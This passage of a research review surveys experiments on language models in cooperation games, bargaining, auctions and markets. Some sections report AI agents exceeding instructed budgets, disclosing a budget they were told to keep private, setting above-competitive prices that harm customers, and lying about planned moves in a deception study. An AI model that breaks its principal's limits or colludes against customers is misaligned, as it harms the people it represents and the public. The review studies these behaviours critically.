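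Affonso suggests that the first group treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but this can't be true of Opus 4.6, which almost never cooperated with an opponent that had just defected. It cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9. The simplest reading is that it kept responding in kind and that the approaching end of the game made no difference.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the play predicted by a theory that David Kreps and colleagues published in 1982. If there is some chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, even a selfish player benefits from cooperating for most of the game and defecting near the end. If the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns the most, the 32 points calculated earlier. Defecting only in round 10 takes one step of backward induction, and it may be a better strategy than taking all ten steps and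 defecting in every round.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in every combination, including each model with itself. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games, while the other four still cooperated to the end.

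Judgments of the players' rationality should also take into account what they know about when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of choices through 15 rounds. The first version of the paper scored this against backward induction, but the revised version withdraws that comparison because the prompts never revealed when the game would end.

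### Why some models ignore the end

In Teo's public goods game, the small Qwen 2.5 models mostly didn't change their play in an announced final round, while the Gemini 3 models always defected in it. Model size may explain the Qwen result, but it can't explain the whole difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are large models and didn't defect in the final round either. GPT-4 also didn't change its play in the last round of Akata and colleagues' experiments.

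The answer format could also matter. Pal and colleagues' main prompt demanded a single character with no explanation, whereas Affonso let models write out their reasons. A model without a reasoning mode may need that space to work out what the last round changes. GPT-4.1 defected in Affonso's games, while GPT-4o didn't defect in Pal and colleagues' games. These are different models, though, and a better test of the format's effect would be to give one model both formats.

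Gemini 3's written reasons refer to trust and reputation up to round 9, then to strategy and defection in round 10, which suggests that it took the end of the game into account. When a model keeps cooperating in the last round, its choice alone doesn't show whether it missed the significance of that round or recognized it and cooperated anyway. Asking the model which action would earn more points in that round would help distinguish these explanations.

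### Changes between versions

Cooperation rates fell across successive versions of OpenAI's Mini and Nano models and rose across versions of Google's Flash models. The Mini rate fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini, and the Nano rate fell from 15.1 to 1.5 percent. The Flash rate rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 28.5 percent in version 2.5 and 56.8 percent in version 3.

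Affonso reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI models, but this compares a Mini model with a Nano model. Within the Mini line, cooperation falls about eightfold. Affonso also warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That is wrong, because defection less than doubles, from about 50 to 94 percent.

The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.3 only 23.0 percent, but the rate rose again to 48.4 percent in GPT-5.4. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2 percent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new version can behave very differently from the last one, in a direction that is hard to predict, so these numbers are no guide to later models such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

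Affonso also argues that the developer is the best predictor of how cooperative a model is. The developer is a good predictor for Anthropic's four frontier models, which lie within 2.5 percentage points of one another. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, so knowing that a model comes from either company helps very little in predicting how cooperative it is.

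### Public goods and models that reason

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, while a public goods game lets researchers study free-riding in a group. In the linear version, player i starts with e tokens, contributes c_i of them, and earns

$$e - c_i + r\sum_j c_j ,$$

where r is what each contributed token returns to every player. There is a dilemma when r is below 1 but r times the number of players is above 1. Take the earlier example of four players with 20 tokens each and r = 0.4. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44. If the free rider joined in, all four would earn 32. Joining in would therefore cost the free rider 12 tokens and give each of the others 8 more.

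In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a version of this game for 15 rounds. In each round the agents first chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish one another. The prompts gave the rules but no goal. Models without a reasoning mode contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) out of 20, while people in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini at 5.4 and o1-preview at 9.2.

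In one of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Nobody had told it to maximise its own payoff, so it seems to have adopted that selfish goal on its own.

Contributions by o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests that more reasoning means less cooperation. But the high setting had only one run, and the agents in it earned 37.0 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. They punished relatively often, and each token spent on punishment took another three from its target. The models generally preferred rewards, which transfer tokens from giver to receiver and leave the group's total unchanged.

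*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used one-shot games to compare models with and without reasoning in four model families. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated, and the average share it gave away in a dictator game. The first figure in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Share given away |
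|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99, 93 | 100, 96 | 41, 32 |

Reasoning models cooperated less than non-reasoning models in every family, though the difference was small for Claude. The dictator game helps explain why, because the other player makes no move, so expectations about that player can't affect how much a model gives. Reasoning models gave away less in this game, so their goals seem to differ from those of non-reasoning models. But o1 still gave away 42 percent of its money, even though it cooperated only 16 percent of the time. A player that generous would probably cooperate more often if it expected others to cooperate too, so o1 may also have expected them not to.

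GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. Its cooperation fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. This is better evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation than the comparison between the two models, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Some of the effect may come from writing down a selfish goal rather than from thinking longer.

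Groups of four then played for ten rounds without being told in advance that the game would repeat. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. GPT-4o's cooperation gradually fell and o1's rose. With two of each, cooperation ended below 50 percent.

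Newer results only partly support the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. In Affonso's data, turning on reasoning barely changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 39.8 to 39.3 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 28.5 to 26.5 percent). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than V3. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano do fit the idea, since they cooperated least and are reasoning models, although Affonso's catalogue doesn't class them as such. But the full-sized GPT-5, which also reasons, cooperated for nine rounds with every partner in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

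Affonso's games and those of Pal and colleagues were repeated, which may explain part of the difference. In a repeated game, even a model that worked out its own best payoff could have a reason to cooperate until near the end.

### One model, several cooperation rates

Several of these experiments test some of the same models but get very different results. The table compares cooperation rates, in percent; for Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, it gives the share of tokens contributed.

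| | Affonso, ten games | Li and Shirado, prisoner's dilemma | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 96 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | – | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31 | 3 | 72 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50 | – | 74 |

Affonso reports that cooperation rose across Google's models, starting from Gemini 2.0 Flash. There would have been no rise if Affonso's prompts had led that model to cooperate at close to the 96 percent rate that Li and Shirado found. Llama 3.3 70B seemed to reward defection in Affonso's games, but it always cooperated after mutual cooperation in those of Pal and colleagues. The pattern in Affonso's results is therefore more likely to come from the prompt, or from pooling different kinds of games, than from a general tendency to reward defection.

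The games differ in length, payoffs and the threat of punishment, so some variation in cooperation rates is expected. But these gaps are as large as the differences between models, and even the ranking of models changes. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more than Gemini 2.0 Flash in one experiment and far less in another. A cooperation rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Affonso registered plans to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in the prompts but did not run those tests at scale. Those tests are the most needed before calling a rate a "strategic personality".

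### What communication changes

Letting agents communicate can greatly increase cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, play a four-player stag hunt. The models never cooperated without communication, but when each could send one word before playing, cooperation rose to 96.7 percent. In groups made up of two same-family pairs, communication raised cooperation from 52.2 to 100 percent.

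The messages were not binding and left the payoffs unchanged, so they presumably worked by changing what the models expected of one another. The groups without messages had settled on the worse of the game's two equilibria, which is not necessarily a departure from rationality.

Communication helped less in a public goods game with punishment. At a return of 0.4 per token, it raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128. Every contributed token adds to the group's total, so the loss must have come from agents spending more on punishing one another. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who promised to cooperate became targets.

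When the return was raised to 1 token for each token contributed, communication increased contributions from 55 to 100 percent and earnings rose slightly. But at that return a player gets back everything it contributes, so it gains nothing by free-riding. The result is further evidence that communication helps agents coordinate, but not that it stops them from free-riding when they would gain from it.

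Experience from other games can also change what agents expect. Madmoun and Lahlou had some agents first play short prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, then gave them written lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had drawn from the results. These agents earned 154 tokens in the public goods game, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. Replacing the lessons with generic advice raised earnings to 251, so the lessons had caused the drop. One agent justified defecting from the first round by citing what had happened in an earlier game.

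Agents may also lie in their messages, and *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a design that can detect this. Each agent writes a private plan, announces a move to the others, and then chooses. If the announcement differs from the plan, the agent has misled the others on purpose. An agent that announces the move it planned but then chooses another may have changed its mind after hearing what the others said.

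### Error, goal or reputation

A model may cooperate by mistake, because it failed to work out that defection has the higher payoff. It may instead have a goal, probably a trained one, that gives weight to fairness or to the other player's payoff. Or it may cooperate to build a reputation that will raise its own payoff later. Each explanation implies different behavior when the game changes.

| Change to the game | Error | Goal | Reputation |
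|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the last round | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Defects in it |
| New, uninformed opponent every round | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Defects |
| Ask which move pays more in the last round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Add an instruction to maximise own points | Little change | Defects more | Little change before the end |

The reputation explanation fits the Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 best, because they stopped cooperating exactly when cooperation could no longer benefit them. Pal and colleagues also found that GPT-5 became less forgiving when they raised the chance of the game ending after each round, and that it cooperated less as cooperating reduced its own payoff more.

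GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in at least 95 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Reputation can't explain this, because a one-shot game has no later rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy whether the chance of the game ending was 1 percent or 50 percent, so reputation is also a poor explanation for its behavior.

The last row of the table shows what happened when Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already described the total points as the player's reward. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o went from mostly cooperating to almost always defecting. The models could evidently work out that defection earns more points within a round, so their earlier cooperation seems to have come from a different goal, which the new sentence overrode, rather than from an error.

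But constant defection is a bad way to maximise points in a long game against an opponent that returns cooperation. The models seem to have treated the instruction as a cue to be selfish without working out what a selfish player should do. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B did better because they kept strategies that reward cooperation.

Affonso's results rule out a pure reputation strategy for Claude Opus 4.6 but, as Affonso acknowledges, don't show whether its cooperation in the last round reflects a goal or an error. A goal seems more likely in such a capable model, especially as its written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Asking the model which move has the higher payoff would be an easy check.

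If models cooperate because of a goal, the existing data could help identify which one. In the harshest of Affonso's four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector earns 7 instead of 5. If the goal is to maximize the players' combined payoff, a model should then defect in the last round against a cooperator, because that yields a total of 7, compared with 6 if both cooperate. If the goal is to be fair or to repay cooperation, the model should still cooperate. Affonso's published rates pool this version with the others, so they don't show how models played in it.

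Changing the opponent is another useful test of why a model cooperates. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* includes 100-round games against one fixed opponent and against opponents who keep changing. When opponents change, the agent receives no history of the one it is facing. A model that cooperates only to build a reputation should cooperate much less in these games.

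The table leaves out another possible reason to cooperate. If the other player is certain to make the same choice, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. A selfish model facing its own copy might therefore cooperate even in a single round, though standard game theory rejects this argument because neither player's choice causes the other's. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that something like this does affect them. When the other player's choices matched their own, the models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy. Telling a model that its opponent's choices are unconnected to its own would remove this reason to cooperate but leave any concern for the opponent's payoff in place.

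## Experiments on bargaining, auctions and markets

Buyers and sellers share an interest in making a deal, but every extra dollar for one comes from the other. Usually neither knows the worst price the other would accept. The price a model negotiates therefore depends on its goals, its guess about the other side and its skill at haggling, and the final price alone seldom shows which of these went wrong.

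### Opening offers and final prices

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so any price in between divides a gain of 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both. Ríos and colleagues call these "strategic equilibria", which is the wrong term. In an equilibrium, no model could gain by changing its strategy. They did not show this, and GPT-4.1 mini very probably could have gained.

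In a test for anchoring, the tendency for the first number mentioned to pull later judgements towards it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 bargaining games against a copy of itself. The seller's value varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. The correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

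These correlations are weak evidence of anchoring. Suppose a seller always opens at 30 above cost, and the two sides always settle halfway between their private values. A higher cost raises both prices, so they will be correlated even though the opening has no influence on the outcome. Ríos and colleagues dealt with this problem by rescaling each price p, using the seller's value v_s and the buyer's value v_b:

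$$\tilde p = \frac{p - v_s}{v_b - v_s}.$$

A rescaled price of 0 gives the buyer the whole gain, and a price of 1 gives it to the seller. In the example, the rescaled final price is always 0.5, so the false correlation disappears.

But the rescaling can create a false correlation of its own. Suppose the seller always opens at 60 and sells at 50, whatever the private values. The rescaled prices are 1 and 0.75 when those values are 20 and 60, and 0.5 and 0.25 when they are 40 and 80. The rescaled prices rise and fall together because both are calculated from the same private values, even though the actual prices never change. Over the range of values in the experiment, two traders who behaved this way would produce a correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.9.

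The real sellers may have behaved similarly. Their opening prices bunched at 50 and other multiples of five, regardless of cost. Ríos and colleagues treat this as a second bias, "semantic anchoring". The bunching suggests a habit of picking round numbers, but ignoring cost isn't always a mistake. For example, if a seller can make only one offer and knows that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80, the best price is 60 for any cost c up to 40, and (80 + c)/2 for higher costs.

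A better test of anchoring would set the opening price at random and tell the buyer that it is random. In ordinary bargaining, a high opening price may indicate that the seller has high costs, so a buyer who raises its counteroffer in response could be making a sensible inference. A random price carries no information about costs, so any effect it had on the final price would be anchoring.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

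*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models over items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Agents made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished them from prices mentioned in conversation. The table covers the negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides. A model's share is the fraction of the available gain it captured when a deal was made.

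| | Share as buyer, % | Share as seller, % | Deals as buyer, % | Deals as seller, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 77.0 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 72.6 | 97 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 57.7 | 94 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 57.6 | 86 | 95 |

Sellers usually did better, probably because they named the first price. The gap between models was also large. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6 percent of the gain when buying from o3.

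Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to opening high and conceding enough to close deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well by opening lower and conceding slowly. Every agent's prompt also included advice to open aggressively and pace concessions, so the tournament partly measures how well models follow bargaining advice.

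Missing a deal can be rational. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's value, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary trading procedure can guarantee that selfish traders make every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A trader who holds out for a better price will sometimes lose a good deal but may still do better on average. Flash's record as a buyer is harder to justify this way, because it captured the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

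In December 2026, Yale promoted what appears to be this research as an analysis of "five leading AI models", according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). Newer models have since replaced all five, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent now.

The ranking also depends on the setting. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models negotiated over phones, cars and houses. o3 also got the best prices there, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. The prompt asked buyers to get the lowest possible price and gave much less advice on how to concede, which may explain why o3 walked away or stalled more often.

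Zhu and colleagues then estimated what a weaker agent costs its user by comparing its prices with those DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models paid 1 to 2 percent more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and got 7 to 14 percent less when they sold to it. The 7 to 14 percent is a fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings, and profit falls by more. A seller whose item costs 80 and normally sells for 100 loses 70 percent of the profit if the price drops by 14 percent. The average sale in this comparison was about 1.4 million dollars, so houses dominate the averages and phones barely affect them.

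Stronger models also did better when agents traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Practical Ecommerce reports that sellers represented by Opus earned $3.64 more for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, a smaller model. That difference is about a sixth of the average price, since the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

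The person instructing the agent matters too. In the experimental marketplace of *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and they varied with who had written the instructions. When Anthropic reran a later market with different models and instructions, it found that the model made more difference than the instructions did. These results don't really conflict, because the effect of instructions depends on how much they vary, and instructions from many different people probably vary more than a few versions from one company.

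Warmth helped agents reach deals in a competition described by MIT Sloan, which had more than 180,000 negotiations and used prompts written by entrants from over 40 countries. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* finds that 216 people and several frontier models earned similar totals, although the models traded more conservatively. Purpose-built statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 human sessions at a business school, finds that the best models negotiate at the level of MBA students.

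### Limits that agents break

A budget tests whether an agent can carry out a simple instruction, since a buyer can stay within it without reasoning about the seller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment that was told to spend at most 500 dollars but paid 900 for an iPhone after getting a "discount" from 1,000 dollars.

Overall, Qwen2.5-7B broke its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent. o3 was a better negotiator than GPT-4o mini but broke its budget more often, in 2.7 percent of cases compared with 0.4 percent. These rates include budgets below the seller's cost, which Zhu and colleagues chose to test whether agents would refuse an impossible deal. No model broke a budget that covered the retail price.

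In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a third of the negotiations had no price that suited both sides. Agents seldom accepted a loss, but o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit in 11.5 percent of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. o3 never did this to a copy of itself. Testing an agent against a mild opponent can therefore make it look safer than it is.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. Often, the seller had asked about the budget and the buyer had revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then moved its price towards that figure. This was shrewd, because the budget showed how much the buyer could pay. The buyer's mistake was to accept a price above the retail price, which it already knew.

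Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with smaller budgets got larger discounts, and infer that a generous budget makes an agent bargain less. The budget limit itself explains part of this result. A buyer that can afford only the wholesale price must get a large discount, exceed its budget or buy nothing, so its purchases within budget will show large discounts however hard it bargains. A fairer test would compare a budget equal to the retail price with one 20 percent above it, since both allow a purchase at retail.

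The results may also contain measurement error, because GPT-4o read the conversations to determine what price the agents had agreed on. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining experiment, for example, the first analysis made the success rate of free-form negotiation look much lower than it was, because the software missed some agreements. The corrected rate was about 97 percent for one model and 93 percent for the other, and requiring agents to use a fixed message format raised both to 100 percent.

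### The order of offers and what each side knows

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each against copies of itself. In the bargaining game, the agents learned either only whether a worthwhile deal existed or the exact private values of both sides. All agents were instructed to maximise their own gain.

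Bargaining with only two messages, an offer and a reply, is an ultimatum game. If the buyer's and seller's values are both known, backward induction gives the first mover nearly all the gain from trade. GPT-5.1 came very close to this result with exact information, as its sellers captured 97.3 percent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it. With less information, the figures were 68.8 and 27.4 percent.

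The prediction is the same with six messages. The sixth can only accept or reject, so the side that starts also makes the last offer, in message five, and can wait for it. Most models shared more evenly when they had more time to talk, however. Erdogan and colleagues score an agreement at price p between a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v as

$$W = \frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2},$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a 90/10 split. Between two messages and six, Claude Opus 5.5's average score with exact information rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Grok 4.7 stayed close to the equilibrium as a seller, taking 98.7 percent when it started and 17.4 percent when it didn't.

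Erdogan and colleagues treat the even splits as better outcomes. They may be better for a marketplace, but an agent told to maximise its own gain should not split evenly if the other side would accept less. Opus may favour fairness, or it may predict that a copy of itself would refuse a poor offer. An experimenter could test these explanations by having Opus make the last offer to a program, after telling Opus that the program will accept any gain.

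GPT-5.1 seems to have taken the value of the last offer into account. When it had exact information, 57 percent of its six-message negotiations reached message five, compared with 17 percent when it was told only that a deal existed. In about three-quarters of those that reached message five, it asked for a larger share than in its previous proposal, as backward induction prescribes.

In a second game, the agents exchanged goods that each valued differently, so a trade could change the total gain, not just how it was split. Learning the other side's exact values, instead of just its ranking of the goods, helped some models find better trades. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's total from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98 to 91 percent. Sol's agents already found nearly the best trade from the ranking alone, and with exact values they made more counteroffers that raised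 their own gain but reduced the total. With ten types of good instead of two, exact values improved the total for nine of the ten models and left Sol's nearly unchanged, presumably because good trades were harder to find.

### Market rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed only the market's rules for matching offers, keeping the traders and payoffs fixed. Four buyers each wanted one unit, which they valued at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from three trades. Agents knew only their own value or cost and the results of earlier rounds. The table shows results averaged across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

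| Market rule | Share of maximum gain, % | Trades per round |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: software ranks sealed bids and asks and matches them | 88.6 | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction: traders arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5 | 2.42 |
| Posted offer: sellers name prices, and buyers choose | 66.5 | 1.52 |
| Posted bid: buyers name prices, and sellers choose | 66.2 | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining: random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4 | 1.91 |

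Some of these losses come from the random pairing in bilateral bargaining, which sometimes matches the buyer who values the item at 100 with the seller whose cost is 85. Even if every profitable pair traded, the average gain would be 101.25, or 84 percent of the maximum. Gemini's 81 percent under this rule is therefore close to the best possible average, although it is well below its 100 percent in the call market. Claude Sonnet's 33 percent is poor even against the 84 percent benchmark.

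Posted prices can prevent trades for a different reason. Buyers choose at the same time and each seller has only one unit, so when several buyers pick the same seller, only one of them can trade. If three buyers choose independently and with equal probability among three acceptable sellers, they make only about 2.1 trades on average. Copies of one model may make even fewer, because they are likely to pick the same cheap offer.

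The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 84 percent when sellers posted prices and 14 percent when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices was apparently too generous. A fixed preference for fairness can't explain this, because it would have led to roughly even splits under both rules.

How rational a model looks can therefore depend heavily on the trading rules. Gemini's efficiency was 100 percent in the call market but 35 percent in the continuous double auction, while Claude did better in the continuous auction than in the call market.

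Giving agents more information can undo the advantage of a well-designed auction rule. Erdogan and colleagues ran an auction much like Chupilkin's call market, with three buyers and three sellers. When agents knew everyone's exact value or cost instead of only how these ranked, Claude Opus 5.5's total gain fell from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97 to 62 percent. The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers, but some bids were now below the matched sellers' asking prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 30. If the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks 70, each trying to keep two-thirds of the gain, they don't trade and the full gain of 60 is lost.

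This is a coordination problem, not simply a failure of rationality. For a single pair with known values, any price from 30 to 90 is an equilibrium if both agents name it, so each has to guess which price the other expects. They would have done better to agree on a convention such as splitting the difference, but sealed bids gave them no chance to talk. Losses were largest where the potential gains were largest.

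### Auctions and the winner's curse

In the auction that Albayaydh and Zhao used, truthful bidding is optimal because each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. An oil field, by contrast, is worth about the same to every company, but none knows how much oil it holds.

Suppose three companies estimate the value of a field. One estimate is 20 million dollars too low, one is correct and one is 20 million too high. No company knows which estimate it has, so each company's estimate is right on average. If each bids 5 million below its own estimate and the highest bidder pays its bid, the company with the highest estimate wins the auction but loses 15 million, which is known as the winner's curse. A bidder should work out what the field is worth if its own estimate is the highest, which here is 20 million less than that estimate.

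To avoid the winner's curse, a bidder must work out before bidding what winning would imply about the item's value. People often fail to do this. Anand Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 models also suffered from the curse in simulated auctions. The models' bids came closer to theoretical predictions when the prompt encouraged them to consider whether they could gain by changing their bid. This suggests a failure of reasoning more than an unusual goal, though newer models may bid differently.

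Overbidding alone does not prove that a bidder fails to account for the winner's curse, since it may value winning in itself or have been told to win. Varying the number of bidders helps separate these explanations. With two of the three estimates in play, the higher one is too high by 13.3 million on average, compared with 20 million when all three are in play. A bidder that accounts for the curse should therefore make a larger correction as rivals join, while one that only values winning has no such reason to become more cautious.

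### Prices above the competitive level

Agents that set prices repeatedly can also depart from equilibrium in a way that hurts customers. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive equilibrium, even though they were not told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt changed the size of the effect, and the agents' concern about price wars contributed to the higher prices.

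The competitive equilibrium in such an experiment is the equilibrium of a single round. High prices can also be an equilibrium when the game is repeated, so they aren't necessarily a sign of bias. Suppose two shops each earn 30 a week at a high price and 20 at the competitive price, and a shop that undercuts the other earns 40 for one week. If undercutting leads to competitive prices forever after, then, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shop does at least as well by keeping its price high if it values next week's profit at least half as much as this week's.

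High prices could also result from inertia. Two agents that begin with high prices and seldom experiment may never discover that undercutting pays. To distinguish inertia from strategy, an experimenter could force one agent to cut its price for a single week. If the other agent is following a strategy that sustains high prices, it should cut its own price in response, perhaps only for a while. An inert agent would leave its price unchanged. Customers pay too much in both cases, but the remedy differs. Better market data might lead an inert seller to cut its price, but would help a strategic seller detect undercutting.

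### Bubbles in asset markets

A bubble occurs when an asset trades well above what it will pay its owner. Laboratory markets make this easy to measure. An asset that pays an average of 10 in each of ten rounds and then expires is worth 100 at the start and 50 after five rounds. Vernon Smith and colleagues found in 1988 that people trading such assets often bid prices far above this value before the market crashed.

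Language-model traders seem less prone to price bubbles than people. Thomas Henning and colleagues reported in 2025 that models in an experimental asset market mostly traded close to the asset's fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. The models' strategies also varied less than people's.

That lack of variety may explain part of the result. Paying 120 for an asset worth 100 is sensible if someone else will pay 130 next round. A trader who expects everyone to calculate the same value has no reason to speculate, and that expectation is likely to be correct when all the traders are copies of one model. A calm market of identical agents is therefore weak evidence of how they would trade with excitable people or other models. A better test would put one model into a market where scripted traders are already pushing up the price and ask it to predict the next price before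 it trades. Researchers could then distinguish buying on a forecast of a further rise, which might be sensible, from buying despite a forecast of a crash, which would be a mistake.

### Position effects in shopping

When shopping agents choose among several sellers, the order in which they see the offers can affect their choice, as it did in the one-shot games. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market of customer and business agents, models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

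Amine Allouah and colleagues also found position effects on a mock shopping page. The models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they preferred, so no single position was best for all of them. They were also less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those with a platform endorsement.

Some of this behavior could be reasonable on a real website, because search engines tend to put better matches first and a shopper who has found something good enough may not want to wait for more offers. Neither reason applies to an agent that sees all the offers at once in random order, unless it assumes that the order is meaningful. Telling it that the order is random would remove that assumption.

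Position effects do the most harm by changing what sellers compete on. If the first acceptable proposal usually wins, sellers have more reason to speed up their replies than to lower their prices.

### From simulated markets to deployed agents

In nearly all these experiments, the agent's prompt includes the exact value of an item to the person it represents, which a deployed agent would have to find out. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to exchange, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent agents to trade for them. The agents' rankings agreed with the employees' own on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and less because of how they traded. An agent could therefore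 pass every bargaining test described here and still make poor trades for the person it represents.

Experiments with one buyer and one seller also leave out competing sellers. A real buyer can usually compare prices, which should limit both aggressive opening offers and the overpayments that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Most online purchases have fixed prices anyway, according to Practical Ecommerce, so bargaining skill may matter mostly for used goods and contracts between businesses.

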